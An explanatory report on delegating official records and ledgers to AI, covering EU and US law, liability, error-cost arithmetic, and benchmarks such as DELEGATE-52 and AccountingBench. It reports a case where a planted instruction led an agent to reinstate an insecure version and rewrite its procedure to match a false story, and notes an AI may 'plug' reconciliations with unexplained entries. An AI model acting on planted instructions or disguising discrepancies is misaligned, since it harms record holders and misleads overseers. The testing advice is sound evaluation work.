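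The European Commission proposed a new wording of Article 22 in November 2025. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on automated decisions with a narrower one that mainly covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, people can still ask for human intervention in other significant automated decisions.

### What the EU AI Act classes as high-risk

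The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts heavier duties on AI systems for certain sensitive uses, which it classes as high-risk. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the Act's wording on public benefits, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. *Recital 58* of the Act explains that such systems can affect people's livelihoods and infringe rights such as those to social protection and an effective remedy. These benefits include housing assistance, so a system that decided Anna's claim would be high-risk.

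The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The benefits office must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

These duties do not apply to some supporting work that does not involve evaluating anyone's eligibility. The European Commission gives the example of a system that uses anonymised data to suggest suitable support services and pre-fill applications for them. Another example is a system that only recommends which office or official should assess an application.

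Even a system used in one of the sensitive areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, it has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

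Copying Anna's rent from the lease would probably qualify for the exemption. However, AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that a system in one of the sensitive areas is always high-risk if it profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically evaluating things such as a person's economic situation or behaviour. A system that estimates how likely Anna is to have undeclared income would therefore lose the exemption.

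Splitting a job into steps on paper doesn't make the steps exempt. According to Cuatrecasas's summary of the draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission reads the four conditions narrowly. It doesn't apply them to a system that forms part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and it explicitly includes agentic systems in this rule. If one AI agent reads the lease, classifies the income and recommends a refusal, the office can't treat reading the lease as an exempt procedural task. Separate tools with an officer's decision between them are more likely to qualify, provided their outputs don't jointly have a material influence on the result.

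The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| AI system | When the high-risk duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Used in a listed sensitive area, such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
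| Intended for public authorities and already in service before the relevant date | 2 August 2030 at the latest, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

A benefits office that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before these duties apply, although the GDPR applies from the start. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as a significant change and end that grace period early.

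High-risk status is a poor guide to how expensive a mistake would be. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight sensitive areas, which include public benefits and the administration of justice but not land registers. The justice category might cover a land register that a court keeps. Otherwise, the high-risk rules would cover an AI system that refused a small monthly allowance but might not cover one that transferred houses to the wrong owners.

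### American state laws on personhood and dismissal

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI systems legal personhood. Legal persons, which include companies as well as people, can own property, make contracts and be parties to lawsuits. Idaho's law, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not change the status of existing companies and municipalities. Other states may follow. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Tennessee's legislature had passed a bill on AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved one by 94 votes to 2.

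Supporters of laws against AI personhood mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* quotes the bill's sponsor, who worries that the operator of a self-driving car could shift responsibility for a crash onto the AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature and too categorical, because they settle the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues.

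These laws change little for an institution deciding what to delegate. They don't prohibit using AI for any task, and courts were not treating AI systems as legal persons before these laws. They do make it harder to argue that an AI system holds an office or owes somebody damages, but they don't settle how to divide blame between the institution and its supplier.

California's SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026, affects decisions more directly. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state, including most public bodies, may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline an employee, so the law matters to any institution that keeps its personnel records with AI. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), a press release from the bill's author, described it before enactment as potentially the first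 such law in the United States.

If an employer relies primarily on a system's output, the bill text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) requires a person to corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, examples of the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The employee must receive a written notice that includes a human contact, and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

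The law has weak points. The reviewer may corroborate the output using the same data that the system used, and errors in that data would then make both wrong. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer might barely notice, although courts can also award other remedies. Still, the duty to corroborate is a useful model for other records. A benefits office could require an officer to find support in the claimant's own documents before sending a refusal, even if no law required it.

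### Why the institution stays liable

When a company authorises an employee to sign contracts, the contracts bind the company. The law of agency governs this relationship between a principal, who gives the authority, and an agent, who uses it. *AI and Agency Law*, from the NYU Information Law Institute, explains that an agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and care. An employee who breaks them can lose her job or have to pay damages.

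Delegation law only partly fits AI systems. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* observes that most laws on delegation presume legally recognised agents with defined duties. It also describes how a developer could set up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it, without the user seeing the instruction. Similarly, a supplier could change how a benefits office's system treats some claims without the office finding out. Kolt (2026) argues that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure that supports inclusivity, visibility and liability. Liability depends on visibility, because nobody can establish who is liable for an entry if the file doesn't show which system made it, on what instructions and from which documents.

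Courts can often hold an institution liable under existing law without deciding whether its AI system is an agent. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it didn't give the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

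Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

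This small-claims decision concerned a company's advice to a customer and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to reject. If an institution could escape liability by automating a task, it would save on both wages and compensation, and the people it harmed would have nobody else to sue. The institution may recover some of the money from its supplier if their contract allows it, but the person harmed by the mistake shouldn't have to take part in that dispute.

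Public bodies can be harder than companies to hold to what their systems tell people. Moffatt recovered money he lost by relying on a company's chatbot, but the Australian taxpayer could not hold the tax office to its own letter. An authority that uses AI for official letters could protect recipients by promising in advance to honour the letters wherever it legally can.

### What a mistake costs

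If the law allows an institution to delegate a task, it still has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile. Suppose that each entry the AI system makes saves an amount *s*, that a share *p* of entries are wrong, and that each undetected error costs *L*. A check costs *c* per entry and catches a share *k* of the errors, which staff then correct at no further cost. The average gain per entry is:

- without a check: *s* − *pL*
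- with a check: *s* − *c* − *p*(1 − *k*)*L*

Suppose an AI entry saves $4 and is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, and that a $1 check catches 80 per cent of the errors.

| Cost of an undetected error | Gain without a check | Gain with a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500, as with a wrong payment | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| $20,000, as with a wrong title to land | −$96 | −$17 |

With these figures, the check saves more than it costs once an undetected error costs more than $250. Above $3,000, even checked entries lose money, and the work should stay with people unless the system or the check improves. A wrong title can cost more than the $20,000 in the example. One forged transfer cost HM Land Registry about £580,000.

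In the formulas, halving the error rate helps as much as halving the cost of an error. But the cost of an error usually varies much more between kinds of entry than the error rate does, so it tends to determine which entries may be delegated. An error in the title example costs 40 times as much as a wrong payment. To offset that, the system would have to be wrong once in 8,000 entries instead of once in 200.

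The check also has to catch enough mistakes to cover its cost. For the $500 error, that means at least 40 per cent. A tired officer who approves nearly everything could easily catch fewer.

So far, the calculation assumes that people make no mistakes. If caseworkers get 0.4 per cent of titles wrong, the checked AI system is $63 per entry ahead of a caseworker whose entries nobody checks. That advantage disappears if caseworkers' entries get the same $1 check, so a supplier that compares its checked system with unchecked staff is mostly measuring the value of checking.

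An institution also has to count losses that fall on other people. If a $20,000 mistake costs the office only $300 in staff time and somebody else pays the rest, automation without checks appears to gain the office $2.50 per entry. Wrongly refusing a benefit is a loss to society even though the taxpayer saves what the claimant isn't paid. The benefit exists to get money to people who are entitled to it, and a family that can't pay its rent may lose much more than the missing payments.

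The averages also hide errors repeated across many files. If the AI system misreads "centre of life", it may do so in every similar claim, and the office could face thousands of appeals at once. In an extreme case, Australia's Robodebt scheme used one faulty method to wrongly demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients.

Suppose a miscopied rent in the Webers' claim led the office to overpay Anna by $20 a month for a year. The $240 total is just below the loss that would justify the cost of a check, so the office could leave copying rents to the AI system and check only a sample of the results. If the system wrongly refused her $300 a month for a year, she would lose $3,600, not counting any trouble with her landlord. That is above the $3,000 limit, so an officer should look at Jonas's circumstances and then decide whether to refuse her.

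## Testing whether an AI system keeps records intact

To estimate the harm an AI system's mistakes would do, an institution needs to know how often the system makes them and whether it changes parts of a file it wasn't asked to change. Suppose a benefits office tells an AI agent to correct the rent in Anna Weber's file, and the agent does so but also changes her son's date of birth while saving. An officer who checks only the rent will miss the wrong date, which will stay in the file until something depends on it.

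Most tests of AI systems measure only whether the system completes a task. In April 2026 researchers at Microsoft published DELEGATE-52, which measures how much of a document is still correct after a language model has worked on it many times.

### How DELEGATE-52 works

Grading edits by hand takes a lot of work because somebody has to determine the correct result of each one. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. If a model carries out both correctly, the document ends up as it began, so the result can be checked against the original.

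One of the documents is a non-profit organisation's ledger, which goes through these steps:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the split, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and scores the match from 0 to 100 per cent.
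4. The next pair of edits starts from the merged ledger, including any errors in it.

Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Philippe Laban, one of the researchers, told the technology news site VentureBeat that the models don't know whether a step is a forward edit or an inverse.

The test has 310 work environments and 2,125 editing tasks across 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word). It also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model doesn't need, much as an office folder would.

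For each field, the researchers wrote a scoring program that breaks a document into its meaningful parts, such as the entries in a ledger, and ignores harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks. They required the score to fall at least in proportion to the damage, so deleting 10 of 100 parts must lower it to 90 per cent or less.

They also tried cheaper ways of scoring. When GPT-5.4 rated how well each document matched the original, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the proper scores among documents of similar length. AI judges tended to give scores that were too high, because a damaged document can look very like an intact one. An institution that uses one language model to check another's results is likely to have the same problem.

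### What happened to the documents

The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows the three best, with the share of runs in which the document lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 55.2% |

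These three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98 per cent, the researchers' threshold for calling a model ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in 11 of the 52 fields. VentureBeat lists earnings statements among the fields where models struggled badly.

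Structured records, the category closest to official registers, did fairly poorly. GPT-5.2 scored 91.5 per cent on them after a single round trip, compared with 95.6 per cent for code and configuration files and 97.3 per cent for science and engineering. Repetitive and numerical documents stayed intact somewhat better than prose, so a table of payments is probably safer than a caseworker's notes, though the differences were modest.

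Most of the damage came from a few large failures. A document often came through many round trips nearly intact, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Losses of at least 10 points accounted for 81 per cent of GPT-5.4's total damage and 86 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A supervisor who looked at the first few edits could easily see clean work and stop checking before a large failure.

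The kind of damage also changed as models improved. For the weakest models, 70 to 73 per cent of the damage was missing content, which somebody might notice because the file gets shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, only 22 to 27 per cent was missing content, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting the entries before and after would therefore have caught most of the damage by the weakest models but little of the damage by these two.

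### Why basic tools didn't help

In the main experiment, models wrote out the edited document directly, whereas an AI agent in an office would work through tools. The researchers therefore gave four OpenAI models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python programs. All four did worse with the tools. GPT-5.4's score after 20 interactions fell from 71.5 to 68.3 per cent.

Laban told VentureBeat that models can't reliably write a new program for each unfamiliar format, and that when they fail, they reread and rewrite the whole file. He recommends narrow tools, such as one that moves an entry within a ledger. In a register, an agent that can only submit a new owner's name for one title can't damage the other entries, however badly it rewrites documents.

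An AI system can still put the right name on the wrong title. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests a similar error in program code. An editing tool usually finds the place to change by matching nearby lines, and if the file has changed since, it may use the closest match. In the worst conditions tested, existing methods put the edit in the wrong place without warning in 99.1 per cent of trials. A stricter tool, which makes no edit if the match is weak or if two places look alike, made this error once in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51 per cent of single edits to altered files, against 98 per cent for a more permissive approach.

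A land registry should probably accept the strict tool's refusals. A caseworker can deal with a refused change the same day, but nobody knows to look for a change made to the wrong title. Any test should therefore count refusals and silent errors separately, since a single success rate would make the strict tool look much worse than the permissive one.

### Why a short test doesn't predict a long run

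GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 per cent after one round trip. Its score after ten was much higher than the roughly 56 per cent (0.943¹⁰) it would have been if every later round trip had destroyed the same share of what was left.

| Interactions | Actual score | Score with the same loss every round trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| 20 | 71.5% | 55.6% |
| 100, in a separate run | 58.7% | 5.3% |

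Part of the reason is that each environment has only five to ten different edits, so the test repeats them, and repeating an edit does less harm than introducing a new one. GPT-5.4 finished at about 87 per cent when it repeated a single edit for all ten round trips, compared with 67 per cent on the same documents with varied edits. The slowdown in the table may therefore not hold in an office whose work keeps changing.

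An average also doesn't show how unevenly the damage is spread. Suppose half of the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4 per cent of their remaining content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3 per cent, the same as for GPT-5.4. After ten it is about 65 per cent, well above the 56 per cent that would remain if all documents lost content at the same rate, because half of them are still intact. But the damaged half has kept only 30 per cent of its content, and that matters more to the people in those files than the average does.

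A short test can also make a system look safer than it is. After one round trip, GPT-5 had lost at least 10 points in 14.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 13.9 per cent. After ten, the shares were 71.5 and 55.2 per cent. Document length also had a delayed effect. After one round trip, GPT-5.4 scored 98.7 per cent on documents of 6,000 tokens and 97.3 per cent on documents of 1,000 tokens. After ten, it scored 72.3 per cent on the longer documents and 91.4 per cent on the shorter ones. This part of the study used one document from each of five fields, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the trend across six document lengths was clear.

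Files that the model didn't need made little difference at first either. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten.

An institution should therefore test a system over as many steps as it will take between checks. If an officer compares the file with its sources after every edit and corrects any mistakes, errors cannot build up, and a short test provides most of the information she needs. If the agent will maintain a file for six months before anyone looks, the test has to include about six months' worth of edits.

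### How far the results apply

Round-trip scores may overstate the models' accuracy for two reasons. First, the test misses some errors. If the model puts a printing bill in the file for travel costs, the merge may still return the bill to its old place in the ledger, and the model gets full marks for a split that would have misled the treasurer. Second, the researchers found that models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a half-finished edit is usually easier to reverse.

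Other features make the test harsher than ordinary office work. Microsoft's clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026), describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and the tool experiment as much simpler than a production system, which might verify each change. Microsoft sells AI assistants for office work, so it has a commercial reason to stress the test's limits, but the limits are real. Most registers also grow one entry at a time, whereas DELEGATE-52 has a model reorganise whole documents repeatedly. Its scores are most relevant to institutions that want an agent to restructure their files or move them to a new format.

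The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Within the study, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 per cent in 16 months. Laban told VentureBeat that if progress continues at this rate, models will soon reach the top of the scale.

AI models don't yet score well on every test of office files. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists scores on GDP.xlsx, which tests whether models can follow evidence across a professional workbook and answer questions about it. Gemini 4 Neon has the best score, 43.1 per cent, and GPT 6.2 Astra scores 29.7 per cent. Surge AI designed the test and sells data to AI developers. Because the test grades answers, it doesn't show whether a model would leave the workbook intact.

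Even a model that passed DELEGATE-52 might not be good enough to keep a register. A score of 98 per cent on a ledger of 5,000 transactions could mean that about 100 are missing or wrong.

### Accuracy and reliability

Like most tests, DELEGATE-52 averages results over many runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that such averages leave out much of what matters in practice. They borrow four questions from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

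One way to measure consistency is to run each task five times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0.36 if four runs out of five succeed.

Suppose two AI systems process the same 100 land transfers five times each. The first gets 80 transfers right every time and the other 20 wrong every time. The second gets each transfer right in four runs out of five. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but the first has a consistency score of 1 and the second 0.36. Staff may discover that the first system's 20 failures all involve a change of surname, and send such transfers to a caseworker. They can't identify any group of transfers as safe or unsafe for the second system. Consistent errors are still a risk, because dishonest applicants could exploit them if they find them before the registry does.

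Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two existing tests, one of general assistance (165 tasks) and one of customer service for an airline (26 tasks). Overall reliability rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the general assistance tasks, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Results varied between runs even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it.

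Most models still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A benefits office that rewords its instructions should therefore repeat its tests, even if no rule has changed.

An office that wants people to check only the doubtful entries needs a system that can recognise its own likely failures. Suppose a system gets 95 per cent of entries right and reports 95 per cent confidence in every one. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for choosing which entries to check. In the study, recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy than older models' was. They had also become better at giving lower confidence to tasks they failed, but only on the customer service test. On the general test, some of the newest models did this worse than older ones.

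The most common serious mistake in the customer service test was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave serious mistakes out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 per cent.

These findings come from two tests, one of them very small, each using one software setup. They don't predict how a particular registry's system would behave, but they are a good reason to measure consistency separately. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use.

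### Why time horizons say little about registers

Reports on AI progress often use the *time horizon*, a measure popularised by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The measure is useful for comparing generations of models, but a register may need 99.9 per cent of its entries to be right.

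Suppose a system has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5^(*t*/10), which reaches 99.9 per cent only for tasks of about 52 seconds or less. If ten hours is its 80 per cent horizon, the limit is still under three minutes, which is less time than most caseworkers would need to compare a transfer with a title.

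The assumption of constant risk is crude, and the real figure could be much better, since registering a transfer is more routine than most tasks of that kind. But we can't tell from the horizon whether a system that fails half of the ten-hour tasks would get one entry in 100 wrong or one in 10,000.

### Running the system alongside staff

An institution that wants an AI system to reorganise files can learn more by applying the method of DELEGATE-52 to its own records. According to Laban, this takes a set of reversible tasks typical of the work, a program that breaks the files into their parts, and another that compares the parts. DELEGATE-52 reused existing software to read the files in 30 of its 52 fields, so a small team could probably build such a test.

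For new entries, a better test is a *parallel run*. Staff process incoming cases as usual, and the AI system processes copies of them without affecting the real record. The office then compares the results. The system needs the same instructions, tools and permissions it would have in real use, because changing any of them can alter what it does.

Suppose a registry has its staff and an AI system each process the same 3,000 transfers, and their results differ in 60. A senior caseworker, who doesn't know which results came from the system, finds that the system alone was wrong in 40 of these cases, the staff alone in 15, and both in 5. That makes 45 known errors for the system and 20 for the staff.

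The system and the staff agree on the other 2,940 results, but both may be wrong on some, for instance if a skilful forgery misled them. The registry therefore re-examines 300 of these from scratch and finds one error, which suggests about ten in all. Including those ten, the system's error rate is about 1.8 per cent and the staff's about 1 per cent. One error is weak evidence, though, and the true number among the 2,940 could be between almost none and around 50. The comparison between system and staff is more certain than either rate, because shared errors raise both rates equally.

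The registry should also compare the whole test record before and after each case. An ordinary program can list every field that changed, and any change that the application didn't call for is an error. This would catch the altered date of birth in the Webers' file even if nobody thought to check that field.

### Hard cases and repeated runs

A few months of ordinary work may include hardly any of the cases most likely to go wrong, so the office should add some, such as old or badly scanned documents. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tested a question-answering system on clean PDF files and on the same files as low-resolution grey scans with a stamp across the page. A standard text-recognition program read the scans, and the system's score for correct answers fell from 0.825 to 0.244. Its score for pointing to the right evidence fell from 1 to 0 because the program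 garbled the printed labels that identified each passage. A registry whose scanner misreads title numbers could have the same trouble, which a supplier's demonstration with clean files would not reveal.

The test should also include false complaints. For a benefits office, this could be a letter claiming that last month's correct award was a mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a case in which somebody wrongly blamed a software security update for a fault, and a planted instruction told an AI agent to undo the update. The agent ran on the same model, Grok-4.5, in two software setups. In one, it looked for evidence of the fault, found none and changed nothing. In the other, it restored the insecure version and rewrote the standing procedure to match the false story. The case shows why testing the model alone isn't enough, although it is a single example that the researchers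 chose as an illustration and doesn't show how common the problem is.

The office should run each hard case several times. If an agent gets a case wrong one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, five runs 33 per cent and ten runs 11 per cent. The office should report these results separately from those of the parallel run, since error rates on hard cases are a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary ones. Ten runs of 300 cases also can't replace 3,000 different cases, because repetition can't expose a problem that none of the 300 contains.

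### How many entries to check

If an office checks a random sample of *n* entries and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5 per cent of the time is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. If the office checks 300 entries and finds no errors, the bound is about 1 per cent. At that rate, the 4.6 million applications that HM Land Registry receives in a year could still result in about 46,000 wrong entries.

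Getting the bound down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean entries, and more if any errors turn up.

| Errors found | Entries needed to show a rate below 1% | Entries needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A system that is only slightly better than the limit will usually fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05 per cent, it has a 22 per cent chance of processing 3,000 entries without a mistake. It needs an error rate near 0.01 per cent to have about a three-in-four chance. An office that wants to avoid rejecting good systems has to plan a larger sample and decide in advance how many errors it will accept.

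The acceptable error rate depends on how much a mistake costs. Take the earlier example in which an AI entry saves $4 and a $1 check catches 80 per cent of errors. If an undetected error costs $500, automation saves money as long as fewer than 3 per cent of entries are wrong, and about 100 entries without an error are enough to show that. If the error is a wrong land title that costs $20,000, the limit falls to 0.075 per cent, and showing that the system meets it takes about 4,000 entries without an error.

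These figures are correct only if the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80 per cent, a clean sample of 3,000 gives a bound of 0.125 per cent instead of 0.1. The sample must also come from the same kind of work as the entries being assessed. A sample of simple address changes does not show how reliably the system records transfers by executors, so each type of entry that could cause a large loss needs its own sample.

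Small offices may never be able to check enough entries. An office that registers 200 titles a month would need 20 months to collect 4,000. The supplier would probably replace the language model before then, so the old results might no longer apply. Such an office could pool its results with others that use exactly the same setup, or have its own staff continue to register the titles.

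## Keeping financial ledgers

Checking a random sample of entries is one way to find mistakes in a ledger. Bookkeepers also rely on double entry, a much older check that automatically catches some mistakes but not others.

### What double entry catches

When a bakery pays £600 to have its oven repaired, the bookkeeper records the payment in two accounts. An *account* is a running list of changes to one thing, such as the money in the bank. She enters £600 on the left side of the repairs account (a debit), which adds to the year's costs, and £600 on the right side of the bank account (a credit), which reduces its balance. Every transaction adds the same amount to both sides, so total debits in the ledger must equal total credits.

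| What happens | Debit | Credit | Does the ledger balance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The entry is correct | Repairs £600 | Bank £600 | Yes |
| The bookkeeper mistypes one side | Repairs £600 | Bank £60 | No |
| She picks the wrong account | Equipment £600 | Bank £600 | Yes |
| She enters a repair that never took place | Repairs £600 | Bank £600 | Yes |
| She forgets the repair | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

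Three of the four mistakes can be serious even though they leave the ledger in balance. Entering the repair as equipment records a cost as something the bakery owns, which overstates the year's profit by up to £600, and a bank that reads the accounts before lending can't see the error.

Most accounting software won't save an entry if its two sides differ, so most of the mistakes left in a modern ledger are in entries that balance. This check can also mislead an AI agent. If the agent records a £600 transaction as £600 on one side and £60 on the other, the software will accept the entry once the two figures match, even if the agent wrongly changes the £600 to £60.

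### The month-end close

At the end of each month, a company's accountants complete and lock that month's records so that everyone uses the same figures. This is called the *month-end close*. The accountants add missing entries, compare the ledger with outside sources, and look into costs that differ a lot from the budget or the previous month.

They also record costs that belong to the month but have no bill yet. If the bakery's March electricity bill hasn't arrived, the accountant uses her judgement to estimate it at £400 and enters that as a March cost and a debt. This entry is called an *accrual*. When the bill comes in April, she has to remember to reverse the estimate, or the bakery will count the electricity twice.

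Reconciliation compares the ledger with a record the bookkeeper didn't write, so it finds many of the mistakes that balancing misses. For example, a bakery's ledger might show £8,500 in the bank at the end of March when the bank statement shows £9,150.

| | Bank statement | Ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance on 31 March | £9,150 | £8,500 |
| Payment to a supplier that the bank hasn't processed | −£900 | |
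| Card takings that haven't reached the bank | +£200 | |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | | −£50 |
| Adjusted balance | £8,450 | £8,450 |

Once every difference is explained, the ledger and statement balances agree. If the bookkeeper had invented a £600 repair, the ledger balance would be £600 too low and the statement would show no such payment. Forgetting a real £600 repair would make the ledger balance £600 too high. The accountant still has to match individual payments as well as totals, because an invented payment and a forgotten one of the same size cancel out.

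A bank statement shows that £600 went to an oven company but not what it was for, so an accountant needs the invoice to tell whether the payment was recorded in the wrong account. Unpaid bills don't appear on the bank statement, so she also compares the ledger with the suppliers' statements. When two records differ, the difference alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Britain's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that existed only in its Horizon software.

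Someone can also reconcile a ledger dishonestly. If £600 remains unexplained, they can enter it under "miscellaneous costs", which makes the balances agree without addressing the cause of the difference. Accountants call this a plug. An AI system that has to produce a reconciled ledger can do the same, so a test needs to check how the system explained each difference as well as whether the balances agree.

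### A year of a real company's books

In July 2025 Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test of whether language models can close a company's books. Penrose gave the models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared their results with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's after the first month, but later in the year they were off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars.

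The models sometimes miscategorized transactions. They also recorded some transactions before fully understanding the source data, and then struggled to correct them. Once errors had built up, the models became confused and stopped trying to correct the books, which led to more errors.

A monthly close is especially vulnerable to this because each month starts from the previous month's balances. An accountant who can't reconcile the bank account in June may have to find a mistake from February. If a model leaves the February mistake in place, the same unexplained difference reappears every month, along with any new ones. Documents in DELEGATE-52 likewise often looked intact for several rounds before a large loss.

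AccountingBench followed a single company, and its 15 per cent figure is out of date because the models it tested are now more than a year old. The delay before errors appeared is still a reason to be wary of a supplier that demonstrates one clean month.

### Scores from companies that sell accounting software

The most frequently updated scores come from DualEntry, a company that sells AI-powered accounting software. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) sets 101 tasks in eight categories, including classifying bank transactions, creating journal entries (balanced sets of debits and credits), reconciling bank accounts and closing the month's books. The best score has risen with each release.

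| Release in 2026 | Models tested | Best model | Tasks correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First release | 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.0% |
| March | 19 | GPT-5.4 | 77.3% |
| April | 10, according to one report | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.2% |
| August | 42 | Grok 4.5 | 84.2% |

We can't treat the whole rise from 66.0 to 84.2 per cent as progress in the models, because DualEntry seems to have changed how it ran or graded the test. The number of tasks stayed at 101, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6 per cent on the leaderboard in May and 80.2 per cent in August, and DualEntry didn't explain the jump in its account of the August results. GPT-4 has 19.8 per cent on the leaderboard but 39.8 per cent in an article that Woosung Chun, DualEntry's chief financial officer, wrote for a trade publication. DualEntry may have fixed a technical fault, reworded its instructions or graded differently.

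In *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, Abaza (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 beat the newer Opus 5, which scored 72.3 per cent, and concludes that newer models aren't automatically better. That may be true, but this comparison depends on the score that doubled without explanation. The test is also small. Grok 4.5 got about 85 tasks right, so its score has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points, and the best of 42 scores is probably partly due to luck.

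The gap between kinds of task is more informative than the ranking. ERP News' *AI Still Falls Short of End-to-End Accounting, Despite Benchmark Gains* reports that in the April release, models got over 90 per cent of transaction classifications and journal entries right but only about 50 per cent of month-end tasks. The test has 12 month-end tasks, so 50 per cent is six.

Some of the classification tasks are quite easy. In one, which a DualEntry engineer described in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the model has to choose the account for a $450 payment to Staples, and the expected answer is something like "Office Supplies". In a real office, the payment might have been for a desk, which belongs under furniture. Only the receipt would show what was bought, so a system that classifies payments from bank data alone will sometimes be wrong, however good the model is.

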